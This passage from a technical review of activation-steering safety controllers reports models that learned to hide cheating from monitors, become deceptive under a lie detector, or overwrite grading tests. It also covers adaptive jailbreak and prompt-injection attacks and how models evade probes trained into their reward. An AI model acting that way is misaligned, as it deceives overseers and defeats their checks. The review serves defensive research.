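*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports the most direct test of a steering gate. Its main model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, uses a recurrent state instead of a transformer's attention mechanism. A linear probe scores each prompt, and a score above the threshold switches on a refusal vector for the whole answer. When Bosco and Srinivasan optimised attack text with the gate running, the probe flagged all 100 prompts and 1% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 15% without the gate. The 15% figure suggests that the attack was weak to begin with. On a transformer, the same kind of attack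 weakened the detector.

Bosco and Srinivasan also replaced the steering with a fixed refusal message, sent whenever the probe fired, and this protected the model equally well. The protection therefore depended on the probe's ability to recognise harmful prompts, and the steering added no further protection.

BarrierSteer, the method that Tran and colleagues propose, learns a region of activation space that represents safe answers and steers only when the base model's activations leave it. For training data, they collected the model's answers to nine kinds of attack and used a classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe. Every token gets its answer's label, so even innocuous words in a harmful answer count as unsafe. Four small networks learn functions b₁ to b₄, which should all be positive for safe activations, while at least one should be negative for unsafe activations. A formula combines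 them into a single score B, slightly below the lowest of the four. Activations are in the safe region when B is at least zero.

The steering rule comes from control engineering, where a control barrier function keeps a machine within safe limits by changing its planned movement as little as possible. Here the movement is the change in the activation from one token to the next. For a single combined score, the equations reduce to

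h′ = h + a(h)·∇B/|∇B|

a(h) = max(0, −αB − r)/|∇B|

∇B is the gradient of B, which points where B rises fastest, r is an estimate of how much the latest movement changed B, and α is a constant that the designer chooses. Inside the region, the rule doesn't apply and a(h) is zero.

Suppose B is −2, the latest movement lowered it by 0.5, and the gradient has length 1. With α = 0.1, the push is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, which raises B to about −1.3, so the activation is closer to the region but still outside it. With α = 1, the push is 2.5, which raises B to about 0.5.

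Tran and colleagues acknowledge that this gives no worst-case guarantee about the text. They estimate the region from limited data, and an activation that looks safe at the steered layer can still lead to a harmful answer. Their adaptive attack, which they had not used in training, optimised prompts while the steering was active.

| Model | Nine fixed attacks, no defence (%) | Nine fixed attacks, BarrierSteer (%) | Adaptive attack, no defence (%) | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer (%) |
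|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

The percentages are attack success rates. On Gemma, a perfect score against fixed attacks gave almost no information about performance against the adaptive attack. The 53% figure is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points across runs.

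The results also depend on α. Tran and colleagues say they used α = 0.01, but their sweep shows that only the Qwen figures used that value and the others used 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more often than with no defence, and 61% of the time on Ministral.

On Qwen, raising the strength α from 0.01 to 1 cut adaptive success to under 3%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful from 29% to 77%. On Gemma, raising α from 0.1 to 1 didn't help. The attack may have kept the activations inside the learned region, where α has no effect, or the steering may have moved them into the region without making the answers safe. Logging B and a(h) for each successful attack would distinguish these two explanations.

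With always-on directional ablation, the adaptive attack on Gemma succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 53% for BarrierSteer, but accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 74% to 50%. On Ministral and Llama-2, the attack succeeded more often with the same ablation than with no defence. The derivation for gates compares one intervention with and without a gate, so it doesn't predict which of two different interventions will be safer.

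### An always-on defence under attack

If an intervention is always on, an attacker can't trick a controller into switching it off. In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) tested such a defence for agents that read untrusted emails, web pages and documents containing hidden instructions. For each model, he derived a direction from paired examples that differ only in whether the model follows the embedded instruction. The system then subtracts a fixed amount of this direction from the activations of every token in the retrieved text. This requires identifying where that text begins and ends, but not whether it contains an attack.

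AutoDojo, an automated attacker, rewrote each injection over six rounds against the running, defended agent. The table compares CounterSteer with AGRI and two classifiers that filter retrieved content. AGRI uses a probe to decide when to start the model's reasoning with prepared text. Usefulness is the share of the undefended agent's performance on harmless tasks that the agent kept with each defense in place.

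| Defence | Attack success, gpt-oss-20b (%) | Usefulness (%) | Attack success, Qwen3-30B (%) | Usefulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 100 | 73.0 | 100 |
| CounterSteer, always on | 17.5 | 90.6 | 18.8 | 94.1 |
| AGRI, gated by a probe | 14.3 | 78.0 | 41.1 | 100 |
| PromptGuard-2 filter | 52.7 | 100 | 67.0 | 100 |
| PIGuard filter | 16.6 | 58.2 | 36.0 | 62.7 |

AGRI did slightly better than CounterSteer on one model and much worse on the other. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AGRI's gate, because the two methods intervene differently and AGRI often failed even when its probe had fired. Russinovich also built this version of AGRI from its published description.

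CounterSteer held up fairly well even when the attacker had the exact vector and strength. Gradient-based attacks succeeded in 2 of 52 cases, though with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 13%. In a separate search, Russinovich tried 24 wordings on each of 18 tasks. Attempts to make the agent call a tool of the attacker's choice succeeded on 3 tasks. Attempts to change a value in an otherwise legitimate call, such as a message's recipient, succeeded on 13 tasks, compared with all 18 without the defence.

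The surviving weakness shows that an always-on intervention's fixed strength still determines how sensitive it is. Russinovich fitted the direction to instructions that claimed authority, and some mildly worded instructions had too little of that signal for subtracting the direction to stop them. His probes could detect the model's decision to change a value only once the model was writing that value. Steering during generation as well reduced successful injections only from 13 to 11. A model fine-tuned to resist injections failed on just one task, but its training had included the same families of wording.

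The fixed edit also lowers the model's performance in ways the table doesn't show. When Russinovich placed test questions inside steered text, gpt-oss-20b scored 10.8 points lower on a multiple-choice test and 15.2 points lower on a test of following instructions.

### What a sound adaptive test must include

The test attacker should know the steering vector and everything about the controller, including its weights, threshold, response curve and floor. Lowet and Kurzeja attacked their constitutional adapters with four automated methods, two of them multi-turn, that need only the model's answers and not the adapter's weights. That suits the API services for which they recommend the adapters, but it doesn't show how much of the protection depends on secrecy. Russinovich addresses this by testing attackers who see only the agent's behaviour, attackers who rebuild the vector from the published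 method, and attackers who have the real vector. A similar test of a gated system should give the strongest attacker the gate as well.

The search for weak spots has to optimise against the base model and the running controller together, and count only harmful final answers as successes. Tran and colleagues' proposed future work includes stronger attacks that optimise jointly over prompts and steering responses. Testers should record the intervention's strength on every attempt so that they can tell failures of the controller from failures of the intervention.

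A success rate means little without the number of attempts. In Russinovich's search for tool hijacks, about 0.7% of single attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, at least one of 24 would succeed about 15% of the time, close to the 3 in 18 he found, and at least one of 1,000 would almost always succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, so a report should state how many attempts were allowed per request and plot success against the number of attempts. If the curve is still rising at the end, there were too few attempts to find the system's limit.

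The fixed-strength comparison should cover at least zero strength, the floor, the controller's maximum, and the highest constant strength at which the model stays as useful as it is under the controller. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) sets up part of this comparison by testing unconditional steering, CAST and a probe-gated version with the same refusal vector, layer and strength. An adaptive test should run a new search against each version and try every successful prompt on all the others. If the gated system still looks safer than the same intervention at its maximum, the tester should check whether the intervention causes harm or the search against the gate was too weak.

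Testing a defence with one attack method is not enough, because the attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), which tests a defence against injected instructions, uses four families of attackers with different levels of access and reports the worst result. The model that proposes the attacks is different from both the target and the judge. The defence stopped 94% of the fixed attacks and 87% of the adaptive ones.

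The final run should use requests that played no part in choosing the controller's settings. Russinovich rejected a rival configuration that won every comparison during development but lost on the held-out test.

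## Training a model while the controller is active

Training the base model while the controller is active can unintentionally find weights that keep the intervention weak, much as an attacker searches for prompts that do so. Whether this happens depends on which parts the developers train and what they reward.

| Arrangement | What changes | Where pressure on the controller comes from |
|---|---|---|
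| Both parts frozen | Neither network | People or programs that select among prompts, settings or answers |
| Base model fine-tuned later for another purpose | Base model | No direct pressure, but the activations shift and the controller may misread them |
| Base model trained with the intervention active | Base model | A reward for the steered answer, which depends on the strength |
| Controller's score used as a reward or penalty | Base model | The score itself |

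Freezing the model and the controller stops gradient updates, but selection can still favour outputs that the controller misjudges. If a system generates 16 answers to each prompt and returns the one with the lowest risk score, it favours safe answers, but also harmful ones whose risk the controller underestimates. The same kind of selection happens more slowly when a team tries 20 system prompts and keeps the one with the fewest interventions.

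### How far a proxy can be pushed

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) for reward models, which are networks that predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its outputs, then optimised a language model to score highly on each proxy. As the optimisation continued, the language model's score from the large reward model first rose and then fell.

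They described the curves with the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the two models' outputs differ. For best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the true score is

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β log d)

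where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 148 answers, and is back at zero at d = 4. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at about 2.7 and the return to zero at about 7.4. Past the peak, further optimisation makes the answers worse even if the proxy's score keeps improving.

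Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences barely better than chance. The size of the optimised model mattered surprisingly little, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

Later work extended these results to methods that train a language model directly on preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning, even though they use no separate reward model.

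Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the useful distance. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and σ is the spread of the true rewards. Allowing K to grow beyond the logarithm brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7. Ten times as much data raises it only to 11. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, the results closely matched the predicted dependence on the amount of data.

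A strength controller learns from labels or measured strengths rather than from pairwise comparisons, so these numbers don't apply directly. But some controllers use very little data. AdaSteer uses at most 15 answered harmful prompts per model to set its lines, and DSAS uses 64 sentences for each gate. That may be enough to steer a frozen model, but it is a poor basis for a training target.

### When the base model changes for other reasons

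Suppose a company fine-tunes its assistant on customer-service conversations and leaves the controller unchanged. The risk score can shift because fine-tuning changes the assistant's activations, while the controller's weights still fit the old ones. This training doesn't reward a low risk score, so there is no reason to expect the score to shift in a particular direction.

Some probes remain accurate after such changes. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models with rewards that could favor bluffing. On one logic task, the models largely stopped giving the honest answer where it mattered, but a linear probe fitted before training could still detect the truth from the activations. The probe played no part in the reward, so the models gained nothing by changing what it measured.

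Training can also weaken the intervention itself. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering directly into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on ordinary data. One intervention suppressed refusal, cutting the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, raised the rate to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the examples were refusals. By the team's measure, the intervention lost 69% of its effect. It lost only 2% after reinforcement learning from human feedback on different data. Because the data and settings differed, the comparison doesn't show which training method weakens the intervention less.

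On average, fine-tuning restored only 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights, so the refusals must have returned some other way. A builder who only checks that the steering vector is still in place can therefore miss the loss of its effect. Fine-tuning made the models safer in this experiment. The same process could plausibly weaken a vector that causes refusals, for instance if the new data contain compliant answers to borderline requests, but Glass and colleagues didn't test that.

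Steered behaviour should be tested again after further training, and for a strength controller, the test should cover the score and the intervention separately. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) checks whether a probe still reads a model correctly by comparing its score on the trained model's activations with its score on the original model's. A builder can do this after every update with a stored set of harmful and harmless conversations. If the scores on harmful text fall, the builder needs to retrain the probe and then refit the threshold and response curve. Even if the scores haven't changed, the builder needs to measure again the strength at which the new model starts refusing.

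### Two paths through an active intervention

If developers train the base model with the intervention on, the reward depends on the steered activation h′ = h + a(h)·v. Write g for the gradient of the reward with respect to h′. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the unsteered activation h is

g + (g·v)·∇a

The first term changes the answer, and the second changes the steering strength. When steering lowers the reward, g·v is negative, and the second term moves the activation to where the controller sets a lower strength. This reduces over-refusal on harmless prompts, but it also switches the protection off on harmful prompts where the judge misses the harm.

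A step gate has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation sends no gradient along the second path. But reinforcement learning doesn't need the gate's slope, because it scores sampled answers and reinforces the ones that did well. If answers score better when the gate happens to stay shut, training still favours weights that keep it shut.

A successful intervention also removes information from the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for safety filters in robotics, which replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the speed limit is 10, the filter changes proposals of 12 and 30 to 10, and both earn the same reward. The policy, the network that proposes the actions, gets no signal that 12 was closer to acceptable. If developers send the gradient through the filter, the part that points towards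 the safe region vanishes. Steering would hide a similar difference if it turned a mildly harmful draft and a very harmful one into the same refusal.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. In the speed example, a proposal of 12 incurs a penalty of 4 and a proposal of 30 incurs 400, so the model again gets more reward for proposing a lower speed. Markgraf and colleagues found that such penalties usually improved the policies, though too large a penalty hurt performance on one balancing task.

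### Learning to be safe or leaning on the filter

The best evidence on what a policy learns while a filter corrects its commands comes from robotics, because researchers can switch the filter off in simulation. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight. The filter corrected any command that would have taken the drone outside its limits, and the policy received a penalty proportional to the square of each correction's size. The highest possible return was 250.

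| Training | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policies flew very well with the filter on and failed almost completely without it. With a penalty weight of 10, they flew equally well either way on average, but without the filter their results varied a lot and they still broke some limits. The policies with weights of 1 and 10 differ by only 3.4 points with the filter on and by about 180 with it off, so an operator who saw only filtered flights could not tell which one depended on the filter.

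An agent trained behind a shield that blocks risky moves can still do worse without the shield than an agent trained without one, even if it was penalised for every blocked move. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents that played a two-player version of Snake. In 1,000 games without the shield, an agent trained without one won 870 and an agent trained behind it won 698. Penalising every blocked move during training raised the shielded agent's wins to 741 or 776, depending on how strict the shield was. With the shield on, all four agents won between 906 and 925 games.

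Other results are more encouraging. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a driving policy needed fewer corrections as it trained. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that penalising corrections worked best among the training variants it compared. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), larger penalties made the final policy safer but lowered its return. Policies can learn safe behaviour while a filter is active, but mainly when training penalises them for needing it.

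A model's dependence on the filter may not matter if the filter is permanent. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game with a learned safety filter active, and kept the same filter on afterwards. In simulation, their policies beat those of eight other safe-training methods. The researchers also proved that a perfect filter, one that stops every unsafe action and leaves every safe one alone, does not reduce competitive strength as long as both players keep to safe moves.

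Strength controllers fall far short of that ideal. They miss harmful prompts, and operators replace them or lose them in outages. Training a language model also changes the activations that the controller reads, whereas a drone's policy can't change the laws of motion that its filter uses to predict a crash. The robotics results therefore probably understate the risk.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) recommends fading out the protection if a team eventually wants to remove it. The shield acts with a certain probability, which the researchers gradually lower, so the agent experiences the consequences of its own unsafe actions while it still has some protection. With a language model, this should happen in a sandbox where nobody sees the unprotected answers.

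There is little comparable work on language models. To preserve a model's abilities under steering, *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024) trains it with steering vectors at random strengths, and in some batches with none, while penalising changes from the original model's outputs. Varying the strength seems a sensible precaution for safety training too, because the model never adapts to one fixed level of protection. However, the paper warns that training a model to change less under steering could in theory weaken steering for every behaviour, so a builder should check that a refusal vector still causes refusals after training.

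*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports that training the weights and the steering together works better than training either alone. This is a good reason to combine them, but weights that work well alongside steering may do much worse without it.

### When the score becomes the reward

The pressure is most direct when developers subtract the controller's risk score from the reward. In an invented example, every answer earns 1 point for usefulness, minus its risk score. Half of the base model's drafts are harmful and score 0.8, while the safe drafts score 0. The same score sets the strength of the intervention, which stops a harmful answer at 0.6 or above.

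| Version of the base model | Harmful drafts (%) | Score on harmful drafts | Average reward | Harmful answers that reach users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After it learns to behave better | 25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| After it learns to score lower | 50 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50 |

The good and bad updates both raise the reward by 0.2, so the training algorithm cannot select for the good one, even though the bad one also disables the intervention.

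The example shows that the danger is greatest when harmful drafts are common. If q is the share of harmful drafts and s is their score, the average penalty is q·s. Reducing q lowers the penalty by s per unit, and reducing s lowers it by q per unit. When harmful drafts are rare, lowering their score barely reduces the penalty, so a base model that already behaves well is under much less pressure to defeat the controller.

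Several experiments show that language models can learn to evade activation monitors when training rewards a low reading. Builders would benefit from knowing the conditions under which this happens.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitor to read a reasoning model's visible thoughts during reinforcement learning and penalised those that revealed a plan to cheat. Cundy and Gleave (2025) recount in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that the researchers applied the penalty directly in training and used the true labels only to evaluate the outcome. The visible thoughts changed until they no longer triggered the monitor, but the cheating could continue. Because the penalty removed the evidence of intent without reliably removing the intent, the absence of a visible plan to cheat became weak evidence that the model was not cheating. Wong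 and colleagues cite later work suggesting that penalising only the final output can also make the thoughts less revealing.

Cundy and Gleave studied a less direct use of a monitor. They trained a lie detector on a language model's activations and used it to help label about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, lying scores 2 − 3t on average, so truthful answers score higher once t exceeds one third. But detectors don't err at random, and a model that finds the kind of lie the detector misses still scores 2 points every time.

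The outcome depended on how freely the model could explore, how many lies the detector caught, and how strongly a KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, lets the model explore by learning from its own new answers, and some models trained with it ended up deceptive in more than 85% of their answers. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, the figure stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. GRPO also produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough.

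*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found a similar difference in a model with one billion parameters. Toxicity remained detectable after DPO with a probe, but supervised fine-tuning with a probe led to partial evasion. The paper suggests that DPO preserves the features that separate good answers from bad ones because DPO relies on distinguishing them.

### How large the penalty should be

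Wong and colleagues studied the effect of the penalty in the most detail. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment where it could cheat by overwriting the tests that graded it. Without monitoring, the model learned to cheat in all ten training runs. In most runs, penalties based on a probe or a language-model judge didn't prevent this, although both monitors had been accurate beforehand.

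Under weak penalties, the model still learned to cheat, without first learning to evade the monitor. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but made the probe's readings drift further. In the most extreme setting, the penalty was proportional to the score and weighed twice as much as a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, almost all of the model's solutions ended up wrong.

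This warning applies especially to strength controllers, because many output a continuous score. If the penalty is proportional to that score, the training algorithm gets feedback on every small reduction, which is more information than a yes-or-no penalty would provide.

The order of events fits the toy example. Cheating first spread through errors the probe already made, and the activations shifted only after cheating had become common. Wong and colleagues note that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause the shift, without any gradient through the probe. This contradicts a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, which had also found that training against probes can end in either honesty or evasion. The disagreement matters because many teams would consider a plain penalty safer.

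A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping correct labels at random, and those that were only 70% accurate did as well as or better than real monitors with equal or higher accuracy. Random errors give the model no pattern to learn, so a builder should care less about a controller's average accuracy than about whether its errors cluster in one kind of answer.

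Rewarding good behaviour too much can also backfire. Bottman and Oblomkov paid b for the verdict that a program was correct, which nobody checked, and r for finding a bug and proving it with a working example. If the model's attempts succeed with probability p, honesty should survive when

p·r/b > 1

For a model with p = 0.735 and b = 1, r has to exceed about 1.36. None of the runs above this threshold ended in a collapse of honesty. But when p·r/b was 3, both code models called about half of all correct programs buggy. Too large a reward for refusing could similarly cause over-refusal.

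Their results also suggest starting with a generous payoff for honesty and reducing it later. On a harder version of the logic task, they trained a model this way, cutting the payoff to just below the threshold. The model remained at least 67% honest in three runs, whereas models trained at the lower payoff from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. The first phase had made honest attempts succeed more often. This schedule depends on a checker that can verify the honest answer, and a learned risk score can't replace that checker.

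### Keeping the controller useful

The simplest remedy is to keep the controller out of the training signal. Developers can train the base model with the intervention off, score its unsteered drafts with a separate judge, and add the controller after training. This removes both ways the controller can influence the gradient. Developers could still choose the version with the fewest interventions, so they shouldn't use the controller's statistics to decide which version to release.

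If a probe must supply the reward, it can read a frozen copy of the original model. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B. The original model processed text from the model being trained, and the probes scored the original's activations, so shifts in the trained model's own activations couldn't earn any reward. The finished system made 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer by itself. The rest came from corrections that the surrounding system triggered, which the model would lose without that system.

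Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model blocks only one way for the new model to evade detection, because the new model can still learn wording that the probe misjudges. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector also used only the original model's activations, and some of their models still became deceptive.

Another option is to discard the answers a monitor flags instead of penalising them. Wong and colleagues found that this completely prevented the drift in the activations when the monitor was a probe, though some runs still learned to cheat by exploiting errors the probe already made. Discarding flagged answers didn't help when the monitor was a language-model judge. Easier training problems also helped, because honest solutions earned rewards more often. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easiest set ended in cheating, compared with 100% on the hardest.

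In two further environments, the team combined several of these measures with more sensitive thresholds and a more capable judge. In medical conversations, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, this reduced such agreement to the level of a model trained without that loophole. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts, but the improved probe barely helped. The probe detected 68% of the bad answers in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

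Any team that trains against one monitor should hold out another and use it only to check the result. But a held-out monitor can fail along with the first. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, and three judges the model had never trained against lost 30% to 34%. All four were language models with the same instructions. A probe, a plain text classifier or a human reader would probably share fewer of their weaknesses. A held-out monitor also loses its value once a team uses it to choose between versions, so it is worth keeping one only for the final check.

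Retraining the controller after each update helps when the activations have shifted by accident. It is less reassuring when the base model has trained against the controller, because the model will train against the new controller in the next round. In that case the developers should change the reward before they retrain the probe. Wong and colleagues tried a probe built from examples of the cheating it was meant to stop. It prevented cheating and drift when they repeated the training runs that had supplied the examples. In new runs it suppressed most of the cheating, but its readings drifted about as much as those of the original probe.

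Limits on how far the model drifts from its starting point help, but they are easy to overrate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at a given KL distance. Cundy and Gleave found a clearer benefit, perhaps because their starting model was already fairly honest and the penalty kept it that way. The same penalty would also keep a misbehaving model close to its original behaviour. KL divergence also measures changes in outputs rather than activations, and Gao and colleagues note that a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while staying within a small KL limit. A team should therefore set a second limit on how far the controller's scores may move on the stored conversations, and pause training when either limit is reached.

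## Measuring what the controller hides

Stored conversations can show that a controller's scores have moved, but not how the base model would behave without the controller. Write u for the share of requests on which the base model would misbehave with the intervention off, and s for the share of those violations that the intervention prevents. If the intervention never causes violations itself, users see a rate of

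v = u(1 − s)

Masking means that v falls or stays low while u stays the same or grows. By this definition, any steering vector that works masks something, because it is meant to suppress harmful output and doesn't change the base model's weights. This is a problem only if the operator measures v without also measuring u, and so can't tell whether the base model is getting worse.

Suppose, with invented figures, that u doubles from 0.5% in an old model to 1.0% in a new one, while s rises from 96% to 98%. Users see violations on 0.02% of requests with either model. The controller has improved, but the service now depends on it more. At a million requests a day, a one-hour outage with no fallback would let through about 210 violations from the old model and 420 from the new one, compared with 8 in a normal hour. The new model's higher u also matters whenever the controller fails undetected on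 an unfamiliar kind of input.

### How feedback hides a fault

Cruise control can similarly hide a fault in a car. If the engine weakens, the controller opens the throttle further to keep the speed constant, so the driver may not notice the problem until the throttle is fully open.

Sconyers, Lee and colleagues demonstrated this in *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops* (2013) with a simulated hovercraft that had to pass through five points. They recorded the thrust commands from a healthy run, then cut the left motor's thrust by 20% and replayed the same commands without feedback. The hovercraft went off course, and the fault was obvious after the second point. With feedback on, the damaged hovercraft followed the points, so its path didn't reveal the fault. A shadow run is like the replay, since it repeats the input and leaves out the correction.

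The controller's effort can also reveal a fault. Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, simulated a simple control loop and added a growing disturbance to its measured output. The disturbance eventually exceeded five times the largest command. The tracking error barely changed, but the control signal grew steadily. They fitted a line relating error to effort on healthy data and watched for departures from it. A lasting departure suggests a fault rather than a passing disturbance.

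A feedback controller measures the result and increases its effort until the error is small. Most strength controllers set the strength without checking the final answer, so their effort is a less dependable sign of changes in the base model. Suppose a gate applies full strength to every harmful prompt it recognises. If the base model used to refuse 90% of those prompts without the intervention and now refuses only 50%, the gate still applies the same strength. As long as the intervention still works, the drop appears in neither the record of final answers nor the record of strengths.

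Engineers sometimes inject a small test signal into a running system to expose hidden faults. Baldo and colleagues consider this promising but risky, because the signal can disturb normal operation. With a language model, the operator can avoid that risk by testing a copy.

### Estimating the hidden rate

In the example above, 5,000 shadow runs would be expected to show about 25 violations with the old model and 50 with the new one. The standard error of the difference is

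√(5,000 × 0.005 × 0.995 + 5,000 × 0.010 × 0.990) ≈ 8.6

so the expected difference of 25 is about 2.9 standard errors. A test that raises an alarm at two standard errors would catch a change of this size roughly 80% of the time. Among 5,000 ordinary answers, the operator would expect to see one violation from each model. Smaller changes need far more runs. To separate 0.5% from 0.6% equally well, the operator would need about 92,000 runs per model.

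The sample has to come from all traffic. Rerunning only the requests on which the controller intervened would save computation, but it would leave out every harmful request the controller missed. A better way to save runs is to oversample suspicious requests and correct for this by weighting the results. Suppose 2% of requests get high risk scores, and without steering 20% of these lead to violations, compared with 0.1% of the rest. If the operator takes 1,000 runs from the first group and 4,000 from the second, then weights the two violation rates by 0.02 and 0.98, the standard error of the estimated overall rate is about 0.055 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for 5,000 runs drawn at random.

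Errors by the judge can obscure rare violations. If the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, the expected counts become about 50 and 75, and the difference shrinks to 2.2 standard errors. People can easily read that many flagged answers and remove the false alarms.

The closest published practice is OpenAI's deployment simulation, which swaps in a new model instead of switching off an intervention. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a candidate model write the next answer. They used these answers to estimate how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than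 assuming every rate would stay the same, but they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Their simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, they also had GPT-5.4 rerun its own conversations, so any difference from its real answers had to come from the simulated environment. This environment, rather than changes in what users asked, caused most of the largest errors.

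A shadow run needs a control, so the operator should rerun each sampled request twice in the same sandbox, once with the intervention off and once with it on, and compare the results. Comparing the rerun without the intervention to the answer the user received would mix the effect of the intervention with any difference between the sandbox and the real service.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also bias the result because they contain answers the model gave with the intervention on. A history of careful refusals may keep the unsteered model careful too. Reporting results for first messages separately avoids this, as does regenerating whole conversations with a simulated user. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but they were comparing models rather than steered and unsteered answers.

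The sandbox should have no connection to live tools or accounts, and few people should have access to its output, since it contains the material that the intervention exists to block. Privacy also limits the sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had allowed their use, removed identifying details, and excluded business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files. An operator with the same limits has no estimate of u for the traffic it excludes.

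A large advantage of real requests over purpose-built tests is that a model is less likely to think it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was close to that for real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make u look too low.

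### Why agents are harder to rerun

The operator can rerun a single answer using only the conversation. An agent's run is harder to repeat because it may involve hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files, websites or databases that have since changed. Giving an unsteered agent access to the live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to estimate.

Replaying the recorded results of the tool calls solves part of this problem. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a replay in which a new model receives the tool outputs from a past investigation and the operator compares its conclusions with the old ones. The replay works only while the new run makes the same calls. If each step has a 95% chance of matching the recorded one, 36% of runs still match after 20 steps. In a shadow run, if the steered agent refused at step three, there is no record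 of what the tools would have returned at step four, where the unsteered agent might have begun to do harm.

Williams and colleagues used a language model to invent the missing tool results. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, where 50% would mean it could only guess. This is encouraging, but the tests used coding work by OpenAI's own staff, and the team had the full state of that code. An operator whose agents act on customers' systems will seldom have the full state of those systems.

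### Reading the strength record

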